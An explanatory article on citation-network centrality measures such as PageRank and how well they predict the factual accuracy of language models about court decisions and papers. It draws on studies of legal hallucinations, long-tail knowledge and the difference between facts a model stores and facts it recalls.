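# Citation networks and the factual reliability of language models

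## What are a citation network, centrality and a model's knowledge of a source?

A citation network is a set of documents with links from each document to those it cites. Court decisions, scientific papers and patents all form such networks, and scholars study them to find the sources a field relies on most. Centrality is a general term for scores of a document's position in the network. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state facts about decisions and papers fluently but not always correctly. A source's centrality might help predict which of those statements are wrong.

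Most people would expect a language model to answer questions about *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision, more accurately than questions about an uncited insurance ruling from one of the 94 federal district courts. Someone might ask which judge wrote the opinion, what the court held, or whether the ruling is still good law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) found this pattern when they questioned four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all since superseded) about 5,000 sampled decisions from each of the three levels of the federal judiciary. The models gave false answers least often about Supreme Court decisions and most often about district court decisions.

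That comparison is suggestive but imprecise. The Supreme Court has issued many obscure rulings, so a court's rank is a poor measure of a decision's own place in the network. Some of the questions are also harder for lower courts. A citation to the *U.S. Reports* reveals that the Supreme Court decided the case, while a citation to the *Federal Supplement* could refer to a decision by any of 94 courts.

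P(correct | centrality = c) is the probability that a model correctly answers a question about a source with centrality c without looking anything up. A more precise version of the question is how this probability changes as c rises, with the type of source and the type of question held fixed. If the probability rises too, low centrality is a useful warning sign that the model may be wrong, whether or not citations themselves affect the model.

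### Citation count and PageRank

The simplest centrality score is the citation count, the number of documents that cite a given document. It weights all citations equally, so a citation in a landmark judgment counts as much as one in an obscure ruling.

PageRank gives more weight to citations from documents that are themselves central. It comes from web search: Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, presented Google, which made heavy use of the links between pages. The idea carries over to citations through an imaginary reader. The reader opens a document at random. With probability d, the damping factor, the reader picks one item from its reference list at random and opens that next; otherwise the reader jumps to a random document anywhere in the collection. A document that cites nothing always forces a jump. The PageRank of a document is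 the share of the time that the reader spends on it in the long run:

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\left(\sum_{j \to i} \frac{PR(j)}{k_j} + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here N is the number of documents, the sum runs over every document j that cites document i, k_j is the number of documents in the network that j cites, and S is the combined PageRank of all documents that cite nothing.

The usual d for web pages is 0.85. In *Finding Scientific Gems with Google*, Chen, Xie and colleagues argued for 0.5 in citation networks. They guessed that researchers follow chains of references about two steps long, while web surfers follow about six links. (In their formula, d is the probability of a jump, the reverse of the convention here.) *Predicting the popularity of scientific publications by an age-based diffusion model* (2020) also gives 0.5 as the usual value for citations.

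Five invented cases show how PageRank and citation count can disagree. Cases A and B are the oldest and cite nothing. Case C cites B. Cases D and E are recent, and each cites both A and C. Every case receives the same base score from random jumps. Setting that base to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, and the final scores can be rescaled to sum to 1. Because cases cite only older cases, we can calculate the scores in order from newest to oldest.

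| Case | Cites | Citation count | Score with base 1 and d = 0.5 | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A, C | 0 | 1 | 0.148 |
| E | A, C | 0 | 1 | 0.148 |
| C | B | 2 | 1 + 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5 | 0.222 |
| A | nothing | 2 | 1 + 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5 | 0.222 |
| B | nothing | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 | 0.259 |

A has two citations and B has one, so A ranks higher by citation count. But B ranks first by PageRank because its only citation comes from C, a case that other courts rely on, and C cites nothing else. B therefore receives all the score that C can pass on. If C had also cited a sixth case, B would have received only half as much from C and scored 1.375, less than A.

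In real networks the two scores mostly agree. Chen and colleagues computed both for the 353,268 articles that the *Physical Review* journals published between 1893 and mid-2003, and on average PageRank rose with the citation count. There were exceptions, such as John Slater's 1929 paper on complex spectra, which ranked 1,853rd by citation count, with 114 citations, but tenth by PageRank. The paper introduced what physicists now call the Slater determinant, an idea that became so ordinary that very few people who use it cite the original. In this case PageRank reflected the paper's influence better than the citation count did. But PageRank also placed a 1980 paper with three citations, oddly, among the top hundred, because one of the three came from a famous article with only ten references.

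### Why the scale is usually a percentile or a logarithm

Citations are spread very unevenly across papers. *Citation Networks in High Energy Physics* found that, in a large database of papers in that field, the top 4 percent received about half of all citations and the bottom half received 2 percent. The mean number of citations per paper was 14.6, and the median was 2.3.

Case law shows much the same pattern. In *The authority of Supreme Court precedent*, Fowler and Jeon (2008) counted 220,500 citations among 30,288 decisions in the Supreme Court's official reports, or about seven per decision, while *Roe* alone had 91. In *The Web of Law*, Smith studied nearly four million American precedents and concluded that courts rarely or never cite the vast majority of them. An earlier version of Smith's abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Study Reveals Extremely Limited Scope of Legal Citations*,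 put the top 1,000 cases' share of all citations at about 80 percent. The published abstract omits that figure, so it is safer not to rely on it.

On an ordinary scale, nearly every source falls near zero and a handful lie far to the right. A straight line fitted to such data mostly reflects that handful. Taking logarithms spreads out the low values, because the step from 1 citation to 10 becomes as large as the step from 100 to 1,000. Researchers often add one to every count first, since zero has no logarithm. Percentiles go further and keep only the order, so a source at the 90th percentile outranks 90 percent of the collection, but its percentile doesn't show by how much.

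The choice between plotting citation counts on a logarithmic scale and plotting them as percentiles affects what a graph appears to show. Near the top of a percentile scale, one percentile can cover hundreds of citations, while near the bottom it may separate sources that differ by one citation or none. A curve that rises gradually with the logarithm of citation count can look like a sudden jump when plotted against percentiles.

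### From ranking precedents to predicting errors

Fowler and Jeon wanted to know which Supreme Court precedents mattered most without asking a panel of experts. They treated each citation as a small judgment by the justice who wrote it. They used the authority score, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised for the web, rather than citation count or PageRank. A case has a high authority score if many good "hubs" cite it, and a good hub is a case that cites many cases with high authority scores.

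The scores matched expert opinion well. The ten highest-scoring cases all appeared on at least one of three expert lists of important decisions. One of these cases, the 1958 free-speech case *Speiser v. Randall*, was missing from the 1979 edition of a standard guide and was not added until 1997, although citations from before 1979 already put it in the top ten.

Authority scores can still differ from PageRank. In the five-case network above, case B would have an authority score of zero because its only citation comes from outside the cluster in which D and E both cite A and C. A claim that language models are more reliable about "central" sources is therefore unclear unless the measure of centrality is specified. For American law the measure is usually PageRank, largely because the scores are freely available. Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Caselaw Access Project Citation Graph*, announced the release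 of the citation links among 6.7 million cases from Harvard's law library. A few months later, Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Introducing CAP Case Analysis*, added a PageRank score for each case. Dahl and colleagues used the percentiles of those scores to measure centrality and found that models made fewer false statements about more central Supreme Court decisions.

Judges have reasons to cite a precedent other than its legal weight. *Precedent in International Courts* (Lupu and Voeten, 2012) argues that the European Court of Human Rights cites its own case law at least partly to persuade domestic courts that its judgments are legitimate. *Strategic Citations to Precedent on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Lupu and Fowler, 2013) finds that majority opinions rely more heavily on precedent when other justices write separately. *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Hitt, 2016) distinguishes precedents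 that are generally noteworthy from those whose holdings courts regularly follow.

These objections are serious for anyone ranking precedents by legal importance. They matter less for a prediction about language models, because a tactical citation still puts the name of the case into print. The prediction requires a proxy for prominence, meaning how widely people know and discuss a source, and centrality fails as a proxy in other ways. *Case law retrieval* (2022), a survey of legal search methods, notes that many of the most-cited cases in a Dutch network concern procedure. Courts may cite such a case constantly for one formula and never discuss its facts. The survey also points out that a newly decided case has had no time to collect citations, so a low score can mean that a source is obscure or only that it is recent.

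### Four things to know about a source

A model "knows" a source, in the shorthand used here, if it reliably produces true statements about that source. There are at least four kinds of such statements, and a model can be reliable on one kind but not another.

The most basic knowledge a model can have of a source is that it exists. When Dahl and colleagues asked models whether real court cases existed, the models did well, but partly because they tended to answer yes about any case. A test has to include invented cases to distinguish recognition from this tendency to say yes.

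The bibliographic details come next. These are the court, citation and opinion's author for a judgment, and the authors, journal and year for a paper. They appear in standard places and forms, and other documents repeat them whenever they cite the source.

Content is what the source says. Dahl and colleagues asked models to say whether a decision affirmed or reversed the lower court, state its central holding, and provide any genuine quotation from it. A model can get a decision's name, year and volume right and still misreport the holding. For a lawyer, this is worse than a wrong citation because the correct citation makes the error look trustworthy.

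The last kind is current standing. Courts overrule decisions, journals retract papers, and patent offices amend or cancel claims, but the original documents don't change. *Roe* reads as it did in 1973, and only later documents show that the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A model could memorise an opinion perfectly and still be wrong about whether it is good law. Centrality may also be a poor guide, since critics cite a decision as well as followers, and a decision can stay famous long after it has lost its legal force. Fowler and Jeon give the example of *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 segregation ruling, which remains important in American law although nobody has cited it as authority for a century.

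### Testing without sources, and scoring silence

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A closed-book test measures this knowledge by asking the model questions without giving it access to search or documents. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

Many current systems look things up, so researchers have to turn that ability off to measure what the model itself knows. *ICJ-Graph* (Wannasiwaporn, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested five models, including gpt-5.6-luna, on predicting which authorities the International Court of Justice would cite in 199 decisions, once without tools and once with tools for searching the Court's records. The study also scored a baseline that ignores the case and always names the most-cited authorities, to measure how well popularity alone predicts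 citations. Other closed-book tests need a similar check, because random guessing gets about half of all affirm-or-reverse questions right if the outcomes are evenly balanced, and a model that always names a famous justice will sometimes be correct.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. One kind is a fabricated citation, which names a source that does not exist. In 2023, a Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that contained several fabricated citations from ChatGPT. Models also hallucinate about real and very prominent sources. ChatGPT once attributed a dissent to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 same-sex marriage case, although she had joined the majority.

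A model may also decline to answer or say that it does not know. This is abstention, and how a study scores it can change the result a good deal. Suppose a model faces 100 questions about central sources and 100 about obscure ones, with these invented results:

| | Central sources | Obscure sources | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 30 | |
| False answers | 15 | 20 | |
| Abstentions | 5 | 50 | |
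| Correct, out of all questions | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Correct, out of questions attempted | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| Correct or abstained, out of all questions | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

The bottom row counts abstentions as correct, which makes centrality look almost irrelevant even though the model knows far less about the obscure sources. The row is still a fair measure of how often the model will tell a user something false. If a study reports only one of these rates, readers cannot work out the others.

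Dahl and colleagues counted abstentions as non-hallucinations, which made little difference because the models rarely abstained. Their scoring of questions with false premises mattered more. These questions asked about dissents that the named judge had never written, or about the overruling of cases that still stood. Llama 2 was scored as hallucinating on only 2 percent of them, by far the best result of the four models. Its answers often stated that the case or the judge did not exist. The cases and judges were all real, but the scoring rule counted each denial as a successful rejection of the false premise.

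## Why do models learn rarely mentioned facts less well?

A model might reproduce facts from central sources more reliably than facts from obscure ones, and the usual explanation is repetition. Other documents cite and discuss a central source more often, so its facts appear more often in the model's training text. Each appearance is another chance for training to store the fact in the model's weights.

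The evidence linking citations to model accuracy is uneven. Many researchers have tested whether models answer more accurately about facts that their training text repeats, and at least one team has done so by experiment. A high citation count does not guarantee much discussion, and the link between citations and training text is even weaker because it is mostly assumed. The developers of many leading models keep their training data private, and some citations are in subscription databases and journals that a training set may leave out. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law for how well models recall scholarly references, but they had to use the number of works on a topic as a proxy for its frequency in training text.

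### Counting the documents behind a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of how training text relates to accuracy. For each question in two large sets of trivia and search questions, the researchers counted the training documents that could have taught a model the answer. They mainly used the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families, whose training data is public, and ran entity linking over 2.1 terabytes of text. Entity linking finds names in a text and matches each to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. If the question was which city Dante was born in, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence.

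A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. The team read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent contained enough to answer the question, while another 27 percent contained something useful. The counts are therefore rough, but such errors would normally make a relationship look weaker rather than create one.

The relationship was still strong. For the largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters (weights), accuracy rose from 25 percent on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55 percent on questions with about 10,000.

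Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models that received the right paragraph along with the question showed roughly the same trend.

They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus, picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation, because the questions stayed the same and only the training text changed.

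The experiment has limits. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the corpus, so the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The experiment also deleted every relevant document, so it compared many mentions with none, whereas for cited sources we usually want to know whether 5,000 mentions are better than 50. And both models did so badly on questions with few relevant documents that the deletions could not have lowered accuracy much.

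In a side result important for citation counts, the team found that the number of documents that mention only the subject of a question also predicted accuracy. But that correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) later compared the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer, and how often the pair appear together, and found that the pair count correlated most strongly with accuracy.

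A citation count resembles the subject count because it records how often documents mention a case, but not how often they mention it alongside the judge who wrote the opinion or the outcome of the appeal. So citations should help most with details that they repeat, such as the case's name, year and court, and less with everything else. Neither study tested this on court decisions or scientific papers.

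Kandpal and colleagues also compared five text collections built by different groups in different ways. Facts that were rare in one collection were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Models from different developers should therefore tend to be weak on the same facts.

### Popularity as a substitute for counting

Counting documents is slow, and outsiders can't do it when the training data is private. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tried an easier measure, the monthly views of the Wikipedia page about a question's subject. A user can check these views, like a citation count, before the model answers.

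The PopQA dataset contains about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or where a person was born. The researchers tested ten models of the time on these questions. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, and roughly 0.1 for one of the smallest. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 scored 19 percent, only slightly more than the 15 percent scored by a model with 6 billion parameters.

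For some types of question, a subject's popularity was only weakly correlated with accuracy. Models did well at naming the country something is in, whether the subject was famous or obscure, probably because the name often reveals the country. The correlation was stronger for questions about authors and directors, which are harder to guess. Questions about whether a court affirmed or reversed could easily be like the country questions, so a case's centrality may affect accuracy less on them than on questions about who wrote the opinion.

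Mallen and colleagues used their finding to decide when a model should look things up, a method they called Adaptive Retrieval. For each type of question, they chose a popularity threshold using a set of practice questions. If a question's subject fell below the threshold, the system searched Wikipedia and gave the model a passage; otherwise, the model answered from the knowledge stored in its parameters. The best version reached 46.5 percent accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike, and the method could halve the cost of using GPT-3.

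Looking up fewer facts improved accuracy because the search was poor. On 10 percent of questions, GPT-3 was right on its own but wrong when given a retrieved passage, and those passages seldom contained the answer. Better search would weaken this reason for skipping the lookup, so the thresholds are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing citations. They wrote about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic subjects and general knowledge. They ranked the subjects of these questions by popularity and divided each ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. They measured the popularity of articles, journals and conferences by citation count, and that of scholars by number of works. Less than 1 percent of articles fell into the head, and nearly 96 percent into the tail.

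GPT-4's results were as follows. The rows for questions attempted follow from the others.

| GPT-4 (2023) | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects: correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| All subjects: false | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| All subjects: abstained | 36.3% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| All subjects: correct, out of questions attempted | 63% | 63% | 54% |
| Academic subjects: correct | 15.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
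| Academic subjects: false | 9.9% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Academic subjects: correct, out of questions attempted | 61% | 61% | 51% |

GPT-4 knew much less about the tail but gave fewer false answers there, because it abstained on most of the questions. Llama 2's rate of false answers rose from 30.3 percent in the head to 38.6 percent in the tail. A model that knows less about obscure subjects therefore need not make more false statements about them, provided it abstains. The academic rows only partly test the effect of citation count, since they mix articles with scholars, journals and conferences.

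### How much can a model store?

Each time a fact appears in training text, training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that text more probable. A rare fact gets few adjustments, and later text on other subjects can overwrite them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists this among several proposed mechanisms. The effect is hard to measure in ordinary text because nobody knows exactly how much information a web page contains.

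In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on generated biographies of imaginary people, with random birth dates, universities and employers. Because they had invented the facts, they could calculate how many bits of information the text contained and how many the model had stored. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about one when each fact appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with later work to give a range of two to four bits per parameter.

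A birth date in these biographies is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible dates, which takes about 16 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or roughly 870 million such dates if it has seen each one 1,000 times. With 100 appearances each, it can hold about half as many. (This ignores the space it needs for the names.)

By the same arithmetic, total capacity is not the obstacle for case law. Picking one judge out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so recording which judge wrote the opinion in each of the 6.7 million cases in Harvard's collection would take about 67 million bits, or half a percent of that model's capacity, again ignoring names.

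Each fact competes with everything else in the training text for the model's capacity. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When each appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. An obscure source in a huge web corpus is much like a useful fact that appeared 100 times, though real text is messier than random biographies and most sources are mentioned far fewer than 100 times.

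When the researchers put a label comparable to a web address, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each useful text, capacity fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20. So where a fact appears may matter, as well as how often.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) identified a source of error that would remain even if a model had unlimited storage and error-free training text. It concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule and work out sums it has never seen.

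The argument uses a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose there are ten training documents and each states one fact. Fact A appears three times, B and C appear twice each, and D, E and F appear once each. Three of the ten documents therefore state a fact that appears nowhere else, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next document states a new fact is about 30 percent. Roughly speaking, if a large share of the facts in a sample appear only once, many other facts were probably left out by chance.

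Suppose the model is calibrated, which here means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often statements of that kind occur in real text. Then about 30 percent of the statements it generates must be absent from its training text. The model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and an arbitrary fact has far more false versions than true ones, so nearly all of that 30 percent will be false.

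The simplest form of the result is:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of training documents, and MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The inequality holds with at least 99 percent probability over the random choice of training documents.

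For example, if 200,000 facts appear exactly once across a million documents, MF is 0.20. With miscalibration of 0.02 and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.173. At least 17 percent of the statements this model generates would be false.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that each document contains at most one fact, that documents are independent of one another, and that every unseen statement is on average equally likely to be true. It also assumes that the model generates text freely instead of answering questions. Kalai and other co-authors extended the argument to questions and abstentions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), where a "singleton" is a question that the training text answers exactly once.

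Both versions concern base models, which are trained only on raw text. Further training can bring the error rate below the bound, but doing so worsens calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately making a model miscalibrated. They also found that the exact relationship between singletons, miscalibration and errors varied a lot between models and datasets, so the formula is not a good way to predict a particular model's error rate.

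Kalai and Vempala doubted that their argument explains made-up references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs and in several indexes, so its title probably appears more than once in the training text. But many details inside sources could appear there only once. For example, the outcome of an uncited district court ruling may appear only in the ruling itself, and developers often remove duplicate copies from training text.

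The argument also can't explain most of the pattern Kandpal and colleagues found. BLOOM was still wrong about three-quarters of the time on questions with about ten relevant documents. Even if only a third of those documents contained the answer, the fact would appear about three times rather than once, and the bound gives no reason for a model to get such facts wrong. The cause must lie in how models learn, store or recall them.

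### Popular facts that displace rare ones

One possible reason is interference from better-known facts. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. Instead of Yi Tay, the model named Kaplan, the author of a different and much more famous paper about scaling laws. The researchers think the model associated the words "scaling laws" so strongly with Kaplan that the rest of the title made little difference.

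To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on pairs of artificial sentences. The sentences in each pair shared most of their words, but a small difference led to a different ending, as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". One sentence appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. They then gave the model the beginning of the rarer sentence and recorded how often it produced the ending of the more common one. They divided this by how often the model completed the common sentence correctly.

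The resulting error rate R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where α and P_c are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Going from a ratio of 2 to a ratio of 4 therefore adds as many errors as going from 50 to 100. Errors also became more common when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt, and when the models were larger. The finding about size is surprising, but the models had at most 13 billion parameters, and it is not clear that it holds for the much larger ones in use today.

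If overshadowing matters for cited sources, citation count alone won't fully predict which sources a model gets wrong. A model could be more likely to make errors about a moderately cited decision than an obscure one if the moderately cited decision closely resembles a landmark case in name or subject.

Errors on ordinary factual questions provide some support for this account. In *Popular but Wrong*, about 40 to 70 percent of wrong answers were more popular than the right answer. This is limited evidence by itself, since wrong answers chosen without regard to popularity might be more popular than the right one about half the time. The stronger evidence is that 20 to 40 percent of the wrong answers appeared alongside the subject of the question more often than the right answer did, which would rarely be true of a random wrong answer.

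### Missing facts and facts that models fail to recall

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, its weights may lack the fact, or they may contain it in a form that the question doesn't elicit. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text that comes just before the fact and asking it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. The fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable responses on either task. They tested recall by asking four questions without the surrounding text. Two followed the order of the original sentence (where did Oasis play its first show?) and two reversed it (which band played its first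 show at the Boardwalk club?). The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the study also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rare pages |
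|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, out of stored facts | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored and recalled (the product of the two) | 84% | 60% |

The last row has a gap of about 24 points. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, the gap would shrink by only about 3 points, so failed recall accounts for nearly all of it.

This conclusion calls for some caution, partly because the storage test is easier to pass than the recall test. A model needs to succeed on only one of two tasks to pass the storage test, but must answer all four questions correctly to pass the recall test. This makes failed recall look more common for both popular and rare facts. Also, although few rare facts were missing, they were eleven times as likely to be missing as popular ones (5.5 percent against 0.5 percent).

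"Thinking", in which a model generates intermediate text before it answers, provides further evidence that the facts were present. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. Across models trained to think this way, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but not recalled directly, and at most 20 percent of those it had not stored. This makes sense if thinking mostly helps a model reach what is already in its weights.

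Older and smaller models probably lacked many facts altogether, rather than storing them and failing to recall them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of missing facts was 85 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model and 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. Missing facts may therefore have caused most of the long-tail errors that Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues observed, even if similar errors in newer models come from failed recall.

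It is unclear how far this applies to obscure court decisions, papers and patents, because even the least-viewed pages in the study are from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when choosing training text. Most little-cited sources have no Wikipedia page, so facts about them may be missing from a model's weights. In that case, more thinking won't help much, and the model will have to look the source up.

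## Does a court decision's centrality predict how accurately models describe it?

Dahl and colleagues found that centrality predicted how accurately 2023 models described US Supreme Court decisions. Their study is still the most direct test, but it plotted errors against PageRank for only one court and did not separate centrality from a decision's age or subject. Later studies have tested newer models on legal questions but have not sorted the results by centrality.

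### Fourteen kinds of question

The study sampled 5,000 decisions each from the Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. To spread each sample over time and place, the team drew decisions separately for each year and for each circuit (the area a court of appeals covers) or state. All the decisions came from printed law reports, so the sample leaves out unpublished rulings, which are probably even more obscure.

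Existing databases supplied the answers to nine of the fourteen kinds of question. Four are basic: whether the case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is, and who wrote the opinion. Another four require some knowledge of the opinion or what later happened to it. They ask whether the court affirmed or reversed, or request a genuine quotation, a case that the opinion cites, or the year the Supreme Court overruled it. The ninth asks whether two cases agree.

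The other five questions cover the facts, the procedural posture (how the case reached the court), the later history, the core legal question and the central holding. No database lists these answers in a form that a program can easily compare with a model's. So the team asked each question twice, with the model's random variation switched on, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions between the two answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but answers that agree may also be wrong because a model can make the same mistake twice. Two of the researchers also judged 100 pairs, and they agreed with GPT-4 about as well as they agreed with each other.

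The contradiction test misses many errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, checked 300 of the original answers about central holdings in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. They deliberately favoured answers that had passed the test, which made up 115 of the 300. Only 42 of the 300 were correct. The error rate in this sample was 62 percent according to the test and 86 percent according to the manual check.

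The missed errors may also make the Supreme Court results look better than they should. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the later history of 8 percent of Supreme Court cases and 48 percent of district court cases. The Supreme Court rate was lower because GPT-4 usually said that the litigation had ended with the Court's decision. That answer is often false, since the Court sends many cases back to lower courts, but the test does not count it as an error if the model repeats it.

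On the questions with database answers, GPT-4 gave false answers 58 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 69 percent, PaLM 2 72 percent and Llama 2 88 percent. These figures depend heavily on the mix of questions. Many prompts also requested only the answer, which probably made responses such as "I don't know" less common. A lawyer using the same models in 2023 might have seen different error rates.

### The PageRank curve

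Dahl and colleagues plotted the share of false answers about Supreme Court cases against the cases' PageRank percentile. The share fell as the percentile rose. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, it fell much faster from about the 90th percentile upward, but Llama 2's curve did not steepen in this way. The study gives no coefficient, so it is hard to say how much accuracy improves with a given increase in centrality.

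The researchers thought the bend might mean that models favour the best-known decisions even within the Supreme Court. But a percentile scale can produce a bend like this from a steady relationship. Suppose half of all cases score above 2 on some measure of centrality, one in ten above 10, and one in a hundred above 100. Suppose also that a model's error rate falls by 10 points whenever the score rises tenfold.

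The PageRank score rises fivefold between the 50th and 90th percentiles while the error rate falls by 7 points, compared with a tenfold rise and a 10-point fall between the 90th and 99th. The error rate therefore falls more than six times as fast per percentile, on average, in the second range, even though nothing about the model changes at the 90th percentile. The real scores need not follow these numbers, but they are surely skewed in the same way. Plotting the error rate against the logarithm of PageRank would show whether any bend remains.

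The curve also averages all the questions about Supreme Court cases, several of which could have contributed little to its slope. The models named the right court almost every time because the citation identifies it. They did little better than chance on whether the Court affirmed or reversed, and they almost never produced a genuine quotation. Most of the slope therefore probably comes from the questions about existence, citation, author and cited authority, but the graph does not show these separately. Because the team asked nearly all the questions about every case, averaging would normally flatten a slope rather than create one, so the effect on those four questions could be stronger than the curve suggests.

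Age is a more serious problem. In a separate graph, false answers were most common for the Supreme Court's oldest and newest decisions and least common for those of 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice. A recent decision has had little time to collect citations or appear in training text, so it could have a low PageRank and a high error rate even if it is important. However, the sample ends in 2015, so even the newest cases had several years. The oldest decisions may bias the result in the opposite direction. PageRank tends to accumulate in early cases through chains of citations, but the models did badly on those cases, which would flatten the curve.

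The study does not adjust for subject either. A ruling on free speech attracts newspaper articles and textbook chapters as well as citations, while a ruling on a tax deduction may attract only citations. If the models described free speech cases more accurately in general, the curve could slope even if centrality made no difference among cases on the same subject. The researchers could have checked for this because their data included the Supreme Court Database, which codes cases by subject.

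Some of the correct answers about central cases may also have been lucky guesses. When asked who wrote an opinion, each model named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. A model that answers "John Marshall" for every early case will correctly name the author of Marshall's landmark opinions without knowing anything about them.

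The finding can still serve as a warning, but the curve can't show how much PageRank improves the prediction once we know a decision's year and subject.

### The citation question, where the pattern seems to reverse

Overall, the models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases, but GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern when asked for a case's citation. With three examples in the prompt, it gave false answers for 68.9 percent of Supreme Court cases, 46.8 percent of appeals cases and 27.0 percent of district court cases.

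The explanation is in the study's appendix, which reports how often the models abstained. The last two rows here follow from the others.

| GPT-4, asked for a citation | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| Abstained | 17.5% | 52.7% | 72.9% |
| Correct | 13.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Correct, out of questions attempted | 16% | 1% | under 1% |

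GPT-4 could provide almost none of the lower courts' citations, but it usually abstained instead of guessing. Abstentions counted as non-hallucinations, so its lack of knowledge improved its score.

According to the notes under the study's tables, the researchers dropped abstentions, which contradicts the main text. If they had, GPT-4 would have gotten about 73 percent of the district court citations it attempted right, while the other three models were wrong at least 94 percent of the time. The numbers fit the main text much better, because the percentages of false answers and abstentions never add up to more than 100, and in many rows they add up to exactly 100.

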